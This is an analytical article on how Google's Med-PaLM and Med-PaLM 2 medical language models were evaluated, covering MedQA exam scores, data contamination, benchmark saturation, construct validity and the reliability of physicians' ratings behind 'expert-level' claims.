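# Criticisms of Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2, and the replies of Karan Singhal and his co-authors

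## What Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2 were and what their authors claimed

Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2 are large language models that researchers at Google built to answer medical questions. A large language model (LLM) is a program that is trained on large amounts of text and writes answers by predicting what comes next. Google presented Med-PaLM in December 2022 and Med-PaLM 2 in March 2023. Med-PaLM 2 answered 86.5% of the questions correctly on a test in the style of the US medical licensing exams, and physicians who compared its written answers with those of other physicians mostly preferred the model's. Critics objected that many readers drew stronger conclusions about medical care from such results than the results support.

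Karan Singhal was a joint first author of the main paper on each model. According to his Google Research staff profile, *Karan Singhal*, he co-proposed and led the "Brain Moonshot" that produced Med-PaLM. He has since moved to OpenAI, where he leads health AI research, according to the notes to OpenAI Podcast's *Building AI for better healthcare* (2026). He seems never to have published a point-by-point reply to the critics. Most of the replies are in the papers, one with 32 authors and the other with 35. Google itself made further statements in blog posts and on product pages, often bolder than those in the papers.

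Singhal, Azizi and colleagues posted the Med-PaLM preprint, *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, in December 2022, and *Nature* published a revised version under the same title on 12 July 2023. Singhal, Tu and colleagues posted the Med-PaLM 2 preprint, *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, in May 2023. *Nature Medicine* published the final version, *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models*, on 8 January 2025, with an added pilot study of questions from hospital specialists.

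### The question sets

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. The authors thought the existing medical benchmarks were too narrow, because most measured only multiple-choice accuracy or scored a model's prose with an automatic formula. They combined six existing question sets with one they created, HealthSearchQA, and named the collection MultiMedQA. Parts of it were later used to train Med-PaLM 2, as the last column shows.

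| Question set | Where the questions come from | Form of answer | Examples used to train Med-PaLM 2 (share of the mixture) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) | Four or five options | 10,178 (37.5%) |
| MedMCQA | Indian medical entrance exams | Four options | 182,822 (37.5%) |
| PubMedQA | Research questions, each with the abstract of a paper | Yes, no or maybe | None |
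| MMLU clinical topics | Exam questions in six subjects, such as anatomy and genetics | Four options | None |
| LiveQA | Questions that people sent to the US National Library of Medicine | Long-form | 10 (3.9%) |
| MedicationQA | Consumers' questions about medicines | Long-form | 9 (3.5%) |
| HealthSearchQA | Common health searches | Long-form | 45 (17.6%) |

Most of the argument about exam scores concerns MedQA, which has 1,273 test questions. One gives the drugs, pulse and blood pressure of a 65-year-old man with high blood pressure and a heart murmur, and asks for the murmur's most likely cause. The correct option is a stiffer left ventricle, and a computer can mark the answer. The HealthSearchQA question "How serious is atrial fibrillation?" has no answer key, so a person has to read the model's answer and judge it.

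For MultiMedQA's multiple-choice questions, the authors report accuracy, the percentage answered correctly. For long-form answers, they report ratings by physicians or laypeople who did not know who or what had written each answer. LiveQA and MedicationQA came with reference answers, but the authors did not use these, partly because librarians or automated tools had produced many of them. Instead, they asked clinicians to write new answers to a sample of the questions.

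### From Flan-PaLM to Med-PaLM

Med-PaLM is based on PaLM, a general-purpose LLM with 540 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Google trained PaLM on web pages, books, Wikipedia, news, computer code and social media conversations. Google researchers then made Flan-PaLM by training PaLM further on many tasks phrased as instructions. Flan-PaLM did well on exam questions, but clinicians judged only 61.9% of its long-form answers to be in line with scientific consensus, so the researchers adapted the model to medicine.

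They did so with only 65 pairs of questions and answers. To produce them, five clinicians in the United States and Britain wrote exemplary answers to questions drawn at random from the three consumer sets, then threw out the pairs they did not consider good examples, often because nobody knew the information needed for an ideal answer.

The method, which the authors named instruction prompt tuning, leaves all 540 billion parameters as they are. It puts a small block of new numbers, a "soft prompt", in front of every input. The block is a matrix with *p* rows and *e* columns, where *p* is the length of the soft prompt and *e* is the number of values by which the model represents one fragment of text. The numbers start out random. Training then adjusts them so that the clinicians' answers become more probable. If *P* is the soft prompt, *h* the ordinary written instructions and sample answers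 that follow it, *x* the question, *y* the clinician's answer and *θ* the frozen parameters, training looks for the *P* that makes this sum over the examples as small as possible:

−Σ log p<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *P*, *h*, *x*)

Med-PaLM is Flan-PaLM with this learned prefix. Since Flan-PaLM itself did not change, the 65 examples probably added little medical knowledge. More likely, they changed how Flan-PaLM used the knowledge it already had, for instance by drawing out fuller answers. Singhal and colleagues offer this explanation for part of the improvement.

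### From PaLM 2 to Med-PaLM 2

For Med-PaLM 2, the authors started from a stronger base model, PaLM 2, and used ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the model's own parameters. They trained it on the training portions of five MultiMedQA datasets. Exam questions made up three quarters of the mixture and long-form answers the rest, although there were only 64 long-form examples and about 193,000 exam questions. An average long-form example therefore carried around 1,900 times the weight of a MedMCQA question. The authors say they chose the proportions by trial, considering the size and quality of each dataset and scores on separate validation questions.

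The exam scores also depend on how the authors prompted the models. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before it picks an option. With self-consistency, it does this several times (11 in the main experiments) and the most frequent answer is used, which raised Flan-PaLM's accuracy on MedQA by more than 7%. For Med-PaLM 2, the authors added ensemble refinement. The model first generates 11 explanations with answers, then receives them all together with the question and writes a refined answer. It repeats the second stage 33 times, and the most frequent refined answer is used, so one exam question can take 44 generated responses. The authors did not use ensemble refinement for long-form answers because it requires so much computation.

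### The headline results

Flan-PaLM answered 67.6% of MedQA's four-option questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. The best earlier result the authors knew of was 50.3%, from a smaller model trained on biomedical papers. Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5%, or about 240 more correct answers than Flan-PaLM out of 1,273. That score came from a variant fine-tuned on MedQA alone, and the general version scored 85.4%.

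The 67.6% score belongs to Flan-PaLM, though it is often attributed to Med-PaLM. In the *Nature* paper, Singhal and colleagues point out that their multiple-choice analysis "is of Flan-PaLM, not Med-PaLM". In the May 2023 preprint, Singhal and colleagues give Med-PaLM a score of 67.2%, which they use as the baseline when they say that Med-PaLM 2 improved on it "by over 19%" (19.3 percentage points). Google Research nevertheless credits Med-PaLM with the 67.6% on its project page, *Med-PaLM*. The two scores are so close that the 65 examples from clinicians seem to have done nothing for the exam score, although they greatly improved the ratings.

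Clinicians judged 92.6% of Med-PaLM's long-form answers to be in line with scientific consensus, compared with 61.9% of Flan-PaLM's and 92.9% of those written by clinicians. Raters thought 5.9% of Med-PaLM's answers could lead to harm, compared with 29.7% of Flan-PaLM's and 5.7% of the clinicians'. In the preprint, the harm figures were 5.8% for Med-PaLM and 6.5% for clinicians, which put Med-PaLM slightly ahead. The gap was wider among laypeople, who found 80.3% of Med-PaLM's answers helpful and 91.1% of the clinicians'.

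Bloomberg News, in *Google’s AI for Medicine Shows Clinical Answers More Than 90% Accurate* (2023), used the older pair of harm figures when it reported on the *Nature* paper. Its headline also described agreement with consensus as accuracy, but an answer can follow the consensus on the main point and still contain a mistake. The authors asked raters about wrong or inappropriate content separately, and clinicians did much better than Med-PaLM on that question.

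For Med-PaLM 2 the authors added pairwise ranking, in which a rater sees two answers to one question and picks the better on a stated point, or declares a tie. Physicians compared the model's answers with physicians' answers to 1,066 consumer questions on nine points:

- agreement with medical consensus
- reading comprehension
- recall of medical knowledge
- reasoning
- inaccurate or irrelevant content
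- omission of important information
- bias against a demographic group
- severity of possible harm
- likelihood of harm

They preferred Med-PaLM 2 on eight of the nine. On consensus, for example, they chose the model's answer 72.9% of the time. The exception was the amount of inaccurate or irrelevant content, which was more often higher in the model's answers.

### "Expert-level" and "inferior to clinicians"

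The authors made restrained claims about Med-PaLM. They wrote in the abstracts of both the preprint and the *Nature* paper that it "performs encouragingly, but remains inferior to clinicians". They also wrote that many limitations had to be overcome before such models could be used clinically.

The vocabulary changed with Med-PaLM 2, which Google executives Yossi Matias and Greg Corrado announced in a blog post on 14 March 2023, two months before the preprint. In *Our latest health AI research updates*, Matias and Corrado (2023) called it "our expert-level medical LLM" in a heading and wrote that it "consistently performed at an 'expert' doctor level on medical exam questions", with a score of 85%. They did not explain why 85% counts as expert. In the next paragraph they reported that clinicians and non-clinicians had tested Google's models against 14 criteria and that "significant gaps"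 remained in how the models answered medical questions. Matias and Corrado are also co-authors of both papers, so the bold wording cannot be blamed on a marketing department that had misunderstood the research.

A month later, Google Cloud opened Med-PaLM 2 to selected customers for limited testing. In *A responsible path to generative AI in healthcare*, Gupta and Waldron (2023) described its performance more narrowly, as "'expert' test-taker level". This is the most accurate of the company's descriptions because it limits the claim of expertise to taking tests. Google Research's wording falls between the broader and narrower descriptions, calling Med-PaLM 2 the first model to perform at "human expert level" on USMLE-style questions.

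The title of the Med-PaLM 2 paper also includes "expert-level", but after the word "towards" ("toward" in the journal). The preprint's abstract ends with "rapid progress towards physician-level performance" and a warning that real-world use needed further study. Read strictly, the two papers do not contradict each other, because the authors called Med-PaLM inferior to clinicians and described Med-PaLM 2 as a step towards experts. But *Nature* published the statement about Med-PaLM four months after Google had announced an "expert-level" Med-PaLM 2, and a reader who saw both in July 2023 could easily have confused the two models.

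Singhal's own account of the purpose is more modest than the publicity. He told Bloomberg News that month that the team's "guiding North Star" was to "catalyze the medical AI community to think seriously about" what foundation models, large general-purpose models such as PaLM, could do for health care. In an early 2026 interview for Cognitive Revolution's *Universal Medical Intelligence*, he recalled two ambitions from 2022: to get clinical AI researchers to see LLMs as "something that could actually work", and to think through the safety and reliability work that would make them trustworthy. He gave the later account with hindsight, but it is consistent with the earlier one. A high score on a familiar test and a favourable blind comparison may well be enough to persuade researchers that a technology deserves their attention, but a hospital needs much more than that to decide whether to use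 it with patients.

Critics dispute three inferences that people draw from these results outside the research setting. The first is that a high exam score shows medical ability, as if choosing the right option on MedQA showed the competence of a licensed doctor. The second is that the raters' preferences make the model "expert-level", although the raters were comparing written answers to consumers' questions. The third is that good answers lead to good care, which depends on what patients and clinicians do with an answer after reading it.

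## What the exam scores show: contamination, saturation and validity

MedQA is a collection of practice questions, not the licensing exam itself. Most of its 12,723 questions came from commercial websites, and only about 300 came from practice material issued by the exam's makers. Since the questions circulated online, some may have been in a model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Critics also argue that MedQA has become so easy that it can't distinguish between good models, which is known as saturation. Their broadest objection is about construct validity, or how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. They argue that a high MedQA score may be weak evidence of how well a model would handle real patients' cases. The evidence for these objections varies considerably in strength.

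### Contamination

In the Med-PaLM paper, Singhal and colleagues reported "minimal overlap" between the multiple-choice questions and PaLM's training text, and concluded that memorization alone did not explain the scores. They gave much more detail for Med-PaLM 2. They searched the training text of its base model, PaLM 2, and counted a question as overlapping if all of it, or at least 512 consecutive characters, appeared in any document. They left out the answer options because websites format and order them differently, which would have caused the search to miss some copies. Then they compared the model's accuracy on overlapping questions with its accuracy on the rest.

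The possible effect of overlap on a score is overall accuracy minus accuracy on the questions that don't overlap. This difference equals *s* × *g*, where *s* is the share of questions that overlap and *g* is the accuracy gap between overlapping and other questions. On MedMCQA, for example, 21.4% of the questions overlapped and the model did 4.6 points better on them, which adds about 1 point to the total.

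| Question set | Overlapping questions | Accuracy gap (points) | Effect on overall score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 12 of 1,273 (0.9%) | +6.3 | +0.06 |
| MedMCQA | 893 of 4,183 (21.4%) | +4.6 | +1.0 |
| PubMedQA | 6 of 500 (1.2%) | −7.4 | −0.1 |
| MMLU Clinical Knowledge | 55 of 265 (20.8%) | −1.3 | −0.3 |
| MMLU Medical Genetics | 48 of 100 (48.0%) | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| MMLU Anatomy | 37 of 135 (27.4%) | +6.5 | +1.8 |
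| MMLU Professional Medicine | 79 of 272 (29.0%) | +3.3 | +1.0 |
| MMLU College Biology | 60 of 144 (41.7%) | +1.4 | +0.6 |
| MMLU College Medicine | 47 of 173 (27.2%) | +12.9 | +3.5 |

Overlap had a negligible effect on the MedQA score. The model answered 11 of the 12 overlapping questions correctly, so even if it had memorized all 11 and would otherwise have missed them, they would have added only 0.9 points. MedMCQA is the only set with a statistically significant gap. College Medicine has the largest gap, but with so few questions it could be due to chance.

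The search, however, cannot find paraphrases or translations, and it covered only the base model's training text, not the questions used for fine-tuning. The authors could not establish how often the correct answer appeared alongside the question. They acknowledge that counting only questions that appeared with their answers would lower the overlap but might widen the accuracy gap.

Singhal and his co-authors repeated the search with a threshold of 120 characters. The overlap rose to 11.15% of MedQA, or about 142 questions, and to 56% of Medical Genetics. The accuracy gaps stayed similar, and again only one was significant. A gap of around 6 points would change the MedQA score by about 0.7 points. Some of those matches may be harmless, since 120 characters can be little more than a stock description of a patient's age and symptoms.

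Singhal and colleagues recommend this kind of search over black-box tests, which look for signs of memorization in a model's output, for example by giving the model half a question and checking whether it completes the rest. They argue that such tests "do not conclusively measure test set contamination". This seems right, because a model can benefit from having seen a question without being able to recite it. But the search requires access to the training text, so Singhal and colleagues could not do it for GPT-4, and outsiders could not repeat it for PaLM 2.

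Singhal and his co-authors also fine-tuned Med-PaLM 2 on MedQA's training questions, which is legitimate. They used no other tuning data for the version that scored 86.5%, according to the paper's results section, although the methods section mentions multiple-choice questions in general. That version answered only 14 more questions correctly than the general version. Physicians rated the general version's written answers, so the two headline results in the abstract come from different versions of Med-PaLM 2.

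### Saturation

Within a month of Google announcing Med-PaLM 2, a model with no medical tuning scored nearly as high on MedQA. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), Microsoft researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on official USMLE practice material and on MultiMedQA. With five example questions in the prompt, the public version of GPT-4 scored 81.4% on MedQA, and an unreleased version, GPT-4-base, scored 86.1%. Med-PaLM 2's best result was 0.4 points higher, a difference of about five questions, which is well within the margin of error. GPT-4-base scored higher than Med-PaLM 2 on MedMCQA and on three of the six MMLU topics.

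Singhal and colleagues point out that GPT-4 was less accurate in the version OpenAI had prepared for public use, whereas Med-PaLM 2 scored well even though they had also tuned it to write long-form answers. But the comparison gives Med-PaLM 2 an advantage, because ensemble refinement let it draw on 44 responses to each question. Microsoft researchers then studied better prompting of general models, first with a method called Medprompt and later with OpenAI's o1-preview. Kim and Yoon (2025) report in *Questioning Our Questions* that o1-preview scored 96% on MedQA.

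Scores have since become too high to be of much use. On Vals AI's public *MedQA* leaderboard, the top three models in April 2026 were o1 with 96.52%, GPT 5.1 with 96.38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 96.37%. The first and third are about two questions apart on a test of MedQA's size. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) includes a score of 99%. In *From Small to Large* (2026), even Qwen 3.5 9B, with nine billion parameters, beat Med-PaLM 2.

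PubMedQA is probably saturated too, with a ceiling near 82% instead of 100%. *From Small to Large* concludes that only the licensing-exam benchmark is saturated. Its best PubMedQA score is 81.6%, hardly above the 81.2% it gives for GPT-4 in 2023. But Med-PaLM 2 had already reached 81.8% that year, and Singhal and colleagues blamed most of the remaining errors on faulty labels in the answer key. Their explanation is supported by three years without progress on PubMedQA, while the same kinds of model improved greatly elsewhere. A single human rater scores 78%. *Medmarks* (2026), a newer collection of medical benchmarks, calls MultiMedQA as a whole "mostly saturated" because it consists mainly of basic knowledge questions that leading models have mastered.

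### General models against medical ones

The near-tie with GPT-4 raised the question of whether medical tuning is worthwhile. It does help when other things are equal. In *MedJev* (2026), the small general model Gemma-3-4B scored 39.7% on MedQA, while its medical counterpart, MedGemma-1.5-4B, scored 47.7%. But a better general model can easily outweigh that advantage. In *MedPRMBench* (2026), three medical models with about eight billion parameters scored between 61.2% and 70.8%, while the general-purpose Qwen3-8B scored 74.2%.

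Singhal now favours putting the medical training inside a general model. TMTPost's *OpenAI健康板块负责人：AI医疗健康的上限和下限*, a Chinese article of October 2026 about an interview with him, paraphrases him as saying that a small, medical-only model would soon fall behind the leading general ones. It also quotes him describing OpenAI's method as specialized training within a general model, which he says combines the strengths of both. He was explaining his employer's strategy, not answering critics of Med-PaLM, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in general models. Google built Med-PaLM 2 on PaLM 2, so it was not a small medical-only model, but it was a separate branch and would not have improved automatically when Google's general models did.

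The same question led to a bitter dispute in 2026. In June, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone published a paper in *Nature Medicine* comparing three general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) with two specialist tools for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the general models did better on both MedQA and HealthBench, a set of health conversations created by OpenAI.

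OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. According to Spichak, it alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, because the researchers had earlier asked for access to its system for their own product. It also objected that the general models had already seen the benchmark questions and answers. Oermann stood by the study and said that the authors had disclosed their relevant interests. The contamination objection is reasonable, because nobody outside the companies can search those models' training text as the Med-PaLM 2 authors searched PaLM 2's. But OpenEvidence had not always been critical of exam scores. Kucharski, in *Benchmark bickering*, recalls that it had advertised a score of 100% on the USMLE the year before, and wonders whether it would have dismissed the exam as unrepresentative if its tool had done badly.

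Peer reviewers had raised similar concerns about the benchmarks, and the researchers responded by adding 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Three physicians, drawn from a panel of 12, judged each answer without knowing its source. The general models again did better. Spichak quotes two outside experts who found this test the most convincing part of the study, although one of them, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, thought the general models' fluency gave them an advantage. UpToDate complained that the sample was small and that nobody could reproduce the test, since the researchers had published only some of the questions. A later preprint put OpenEvidence ahead, but the company had helped develop and carry out the data collection and had paid the physicians who judged the answers. The new questions are better evidence than MedQA because the models are much less likely to have seen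 them, but they still can't establish which kind of tool is better for patients.

### Does the exam measure medical ability?

Deborah Raji, Roxana Daneshjou and Emily Alsentzer argued in *NEJM AI* in February 2025 that the field should stop relying on medical exams to test LLMs. Raji explained the argument in an interview, Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*. She is also a co-author of a longer version of the case, which Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML. They cite the first Med-PaLM paper as an example of a claim about medical capability, and Med-PaLM 2 as a flagship model whose developers "tout progress" on a few popular benchmarks. Together, the two critiques make roughly this argument:

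1. People take exam scores as evidence of clinical ability, and the resulting optimism encourages hospitals to use the models on patients.
2. A score supports a claim about an ability only if performance on the test goes along with that ability outside the test.
3. Examiners have refined the licensing exam over decades by observing people. There is no good reason to assume that it works the same way for LLMs.
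4. Real cases are more complex than exam questions, and clinical work includes tasks that the exam leaves out, such as summarizing a conversation with a patient.
5. An exam score therefore cannot establish clinical ability unless someone checks it against real clinical data.

The objection to relying on exam scores rests mainly on the difference between people and LLMs, because an examiner can assume much about a medical student that can't be assumed about a model. *How Can the Clinical Aptitude of AI Assistants Be Assayed?* points out that medicine never relies on written exams alone to judge doctors, who must also pass practical tests and gain supervised experience.

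Alaa and colleagues also tried to do the check themselves. They classified the correct answer to each MedQA question as a drug or a diagnosis and translated it into a standard medical code. They used the codes to search the records of a large academic medical centre and find, for each question, ten progress notes in which a physician's assessment and plan contained the same drug or diagnosis. This paired each question with ten real cases that required the same knowledge. They then measured each model's accuracy on MedQA, its accuracy on the notes, and its accuracy on the notes matched to questions it had answered correctly. They call this last measure α.

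| Model | MedQA | Real notes | Real notes, if right on MedQA (α) | Real notes, if wrong on MedQA (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | about 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | about 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | about 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | about 40% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | about 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | about 39% |
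| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | about 11% |

Every model did worse on the notes, and the ranking changed almost completely. Llama 3 was second to last on MedQA but first on the notes. GPT-4's large drop is hard to interpret because the model often gave no answer. The notes also came without answer options, which makes any task harder.

Alaa and colleagues conclude that a correct exam answer is a weak predictor of success on similar real cases, because α is not much higher than a model's overall accuracy on the notes. But the overall figure includes the cases used to calculate α, so the two can hardly differ much when a model gets most of MedQA right. Comparing α with β, the accuracy on cases whose exam question the model got wrong, is more informative. If *m* is accuracy on MedQA and *r* is overall accuracy on the notes, then *r* = α*m* + β(1 − *m*). For PMY MedLlama this gives β = (0.36 −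 0.45 × 0.75) / 0.25, or 0.09. Assuming that all the published figures come from the same set of notes, this model was about five times as likely to succeed on a real case if it had answered the matching exam question correctly. GPT-4 was almost equally likely to succeed either way. The experiment therefore shows that exam scores greatly overstate performance on real notes, but it does not show that exam knowledge is irrelevant there.

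Other tests have produced similar drops. The best model on BRIDGE, a benchmark of real clinical text, scored 44.8%, although top models score about 92% on medical exams, according to Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026). In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) made exam questions harder by removing the options from some and replacing the correct option in others with "None of the answers is correct". The best model's accuracy fell by 28.4 points on the English exams and by 31 on the Polish ones, even though the researchers found little evidence of contamination. Part of such a drop is inevitable, since guessing is less likely to succeed without a list of options. But the drop still suggests that a clean result from a search for overlap, like the one for Med-PaLM 2, cannot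 rule out that the format itself inflates a score.

The best evidence in MedQA's favour comes from Kim and Yoon, who collected 702 clinical evaluations of 85 models from 168 studies and compared them with the models' benchmark scores. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. MedQA predicted clinical performance better than any other benchmark, with a correlation of 0.59. The correlation was strong for treatment (0.80) and diagnosis (0.70), lower for answering patients' questions (0.52) and managing overall patient care (0.48), and weak for extracting information from clinical text (0.28).

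That is a respectable result for a multiple-choice test, but "clinical" is used loosely here. Two thirds of the evaluations were also multiple-choice, and many of the questions came from quizzes or board exams. The correlation was only slightly lower where people had rated the answers (0.55), so the shared format cannot explain all of it. A bigger problem is that GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, predicted clinical performance nearly as well as MedQA did (0.54). Much of MedQA's predictive power may therefore come from the tendency of generally capable models to do well at everything. The correlation also depends on comparing weak models with strong ones, and would probably help little in choosing between models that all score above 95%.

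Singhal and colleagues had conceded much of this in 2023, before either critique appeared. They wrote in *Nature* that a key challenge in clinical work is eliciting information from patients and synthesizing it into an assessment and plan. They called multiple-choice questions "inherently easier" because experts have often already compiled the relevant facts and chosen cases with a generally preferred answer. In the Med-PaLM 2 paper they still defend such benchmarks as a useful measure of a model's knowledge, but maintain that judging its practical usefulness requires human evaluation of its answers. Alaa and colleagues want proof that the benchmarks measure even knowledge, arguing that a model that has medical knowledge should be able to apply it to a real patient's record. Their own figures suggest that most of the models could do so some of the time, though far less often than the models'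 MedQA scores would imply.

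## Whether physicians' ratings support "expert-level"

The claim that Med-PaLM 2 answers consumers' questions like an expert rests on physicians' ratings of its answers. Physicians mostly preferred the model's answers to those of other physicians. The argument is that physicians are experts, so a model that outdoes them must be at expert level.

The physicians' ratings support "expert-level" only if they are reliable, if the physicians' answers show what a good physician can do, and if the rating form scores answers on what makes medical advice good. The papers' own data leave each of these conditions open to doubt.

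### The raters and their ratings

| Study | Questions | Raters | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Med-PaLM, answers judged singly | 140 | 9 clinicians, 5 laypeople | One clinician and one layperson per answer |
| Med-PaLM 2, answers judged singly | 140 | 15 physicians, 6 laypeople | Three physicians per Med-PaLM 2 answer, one per physician's answer |
| Med-PaLM 2, adversarial questions | 240 | The same pool of physicians | Four per answer |
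| Med-PaLM 2, pairwise ranking | 1,066 | The same pool of physicians | One per pair of answers |

The clinicians and physicians came from the United States, Britain and India, and all the laypeople came from India. Three of the 15 physicians had also written some of the physicians' answers, but none of them rated their own, and at least eight weeks passed between writing and rating.

When physicians judged the 140 answers one at a time, they found almost no difference between Med-PaLM 2's answers and those written by physicians. Singhal and colleagues call this comparison "largely underpowered", meaning it had too few answers to detect differences of the size they saw. For example, raters judged 92.1% of the physicians' answers to be in line with consensus, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 87.9% to 96.4%, so a real gap of several points could easily go unnoticed. In the preprint,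 Singhal and colleagues still reported three significant improvements over the first Med-PaLM on these questions. None remained significant in the journal version, after they corrected for the number of comparisons they had made.

They therefore turned to pairwise ranking, with more questions. A technical fault removed eight pairs, which left 1,058. The results look very different from those of the first study:

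| Point | Judged singly, no problem found: Med-PaLM 2 | Judged singly, no problem found: physicians | Ranked: Med-PaLM 2 better | Ranked: physician better | Ranked: tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with consensus | 91.7% | 92.1% | 72.9% | 11.8% | 15.3% |
| Omission of important information | 88.1% | 87.1% | 64.0% | 6.3% | 29.7% |
| Severity of possible harm | 93.3% | 92.9% | 41.8% | 6.4% | 51.8% |
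| Likelihood of harm | 95.5% | 97.1% | 44.5% | 6.7% | 48.8% |
| Demographic bias | 97.1% | 97.1% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 94.3% |
| Inaccurate or irrelevant content | 90.0% | 97.1% | 14.1% | 26.6% | 59.4% |

The two studies don't contradict each other, because a rater can find two answers acceptable and still think one is better. Physicians said that Med-PaLM 2's answer "better reflects" the consensus in 72.9% of pairs, which doesn't mean that the other answer departed from it. Similarly, when they thought the physician's answer was more likely to cause harm, the risk may have been tiny in both. Ranking is good at detecting a preference but doesn't show how much the preference matters.

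The ranking results also depend on only 15 physicians, who each judged about 70 pairs if they shared the work evenly. The tiny p-values show that the preference would probably hold for more questions of the same kind. They are much weaker evidence that other physicians would share it, because no two raters judged the same pair. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess how much raters varied in their rankings.

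### How much the raters agreed

They did measure agreement on the 140 questions, where three physicians had judged each Med-PaLM 2 answer. They describe it as "very good" on ten of the 12 points and "good" on the other two. Their measure was Randolph's kappa, which compares the raters' actual agreement with what they would reach by picking categories at random:

κ = (*A* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

*A* is the share of pairs of ratings that agree and *k* is the number of categories. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for random picking. Singhal and colleagues count values above 0.8 as very good and those above 0.6 as good.

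Other measures, such as Cohen's kappa, estimate chance agreement from how often the raters actually use each category. The authors thought these measures less suitable because raters seldom found problems on several of the points. This is a legitimate reason, because when nearly all the ratings are the same, a couple of disagreements can make Cohen's kappa very low even if the raters were careful.

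But Randolph's kappa has the opposite weakness, because it can be high even when raters agree only by chance. If two raters each ticked "no problem" 95% of the time, independently of each other, they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the answers. With two categories, Randolph's kappa would be (0.905 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.81, or "very good". Cohen's kappa would be 0, because 90.5% is the agreement expected by chance from raters with those habits. When one rater reported a problem, the other would report one only 5% of the time. The example shows a limit of the measure, not that Google's raters were guessing.

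The raters probably agreed to some extent about which of Med-PaLM 2's answers were not in line with consensus. They judged 91.7% of the answers to be in line with it. If they had ticked that option independently at that rate, Randolph's kappa could hardly have exceeded 0.77, even with the three options on the form. Singhal and his co-authors report a kappa of more than 0.8.

The same reasoning gives a less reassuring result for inaccurate or irrelevant content, where the model did worst. With two categories, raters who each found nothing wrong 90% of the time, independently of one another, would reach an agreement score of 0.64. That already counts as "good", the level the authors report, so the score can't establish that the raters recognized the same errors.

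### The physicians' answers

The physicians who wrote the competing answers had no time limit and could look things up. Singhal and his co-authors told them to write for a layperson of average reading ability, but didn't give them a clinical scenario or say who was asking or why. Each physician wrote a single answer to a question, without seeing examples of what raters tended to like, whereas Med-PaLM 2 was trained on answers that physicians had written as models of good practice.

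The most obvious difference between the physicians' answers and the models' is length. On the 140 questions, the median answer was 337.5 characters long for physicians, 565.5 for Med-PaLM and 794 for Med-PaLM 2. The longest physician answer had 615 characters, so more than half of Med-PaLM 2's answers were longer than any physician's. This also weakens the blinding, because an observant rater who wasn't told where the answers came from could have guessed after a few pairs.

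In an example from the first Med-PaLM preprint, a physician was asked whether stress causes nosebleeds and replied in two sentences that it can, because stress often raises blood pressure, a common cause of nosebleeds. Med-PaLM wrote a long paragraph that also covered blood vessels, made the same point about clotting twice and recommended seeing a doctor about frequent nosebleeds. Singhal and colleagues list the physician's reply among the answers that raters considered incomplete. Someone who only wanted to know whether stress could be the reason might well have preferred the physician's answer.

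Singhal and colleagues concede in the Med-PaLM 2 paper that the length of the model's answers may have improved its ratings. They add that the best length depends on context, and that when someone asks whether a symptom is worrying, it may be better to ask about their medical history than to list every possible cause.

Length probably doesn't fully explain Med-PaLM 2's lead over physicians, though. Longer answers give a model more chances to make mistakes, but raters comparing Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2 found more inaccurate or irrelevant content in Med-PaLM's answer in 21.5% of pairs and in Med-PaLM 2's in 18.4%. The difference was not significant, but Med-PaLM 2's answers were much longer and were not rated worse on this measure. To find out how much length contributed to the lead, Singhal and his co-authors would have had to ask the model and the physicians for answers of the same length.

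The choice of raters also matters. The questions were consumers' questions, but the Med-PaLM 2 paper reports laypeople's ratings only for the two models' answers. Laypeople found 64.3% of Med-PaLM 2's answers extremely helpful, compared with 17.1% of Med-PaLM's. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show whether the people the answers were meant for would have preferred them to a physician's. Physicians are also not necessarily experts on a given question, since a surgeon, for example, is not a specialist in typhoid. Singhal and his co-authors want future comparisons to look more closely at the specialties of both writers and raters, and in their later pilot with hospital questions, raters preferred specialists' answers.

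### The rating form

Google's researchers built the model, designed the rating form and recruited the raters, so one could object that they were judging their own work. For the first version, however, Singhal and colleagues held interviews and focus groups with clinicians in three countries to develop the questions, had three clinicians try the form on 25 answered questions from each dataset, and revised the instructions until the clinicians' ratings converged. They also published results unfavourable to their models, which they could have avoided by leaving out a question or two.

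Still, agreement on how to fill in a form doesn't show that the form measures the right thing. This is the problem of construct validity again, this time for ratings instead of exam scores. Singhal and his co-authors write in the Med-PaLM 2 paper that their form "is not a formally validated qualitative instrument". Validating it would involve checking, among other things, whether raters give the same answer the same marks on another day, and whether the form's separate items measure separate qualities.

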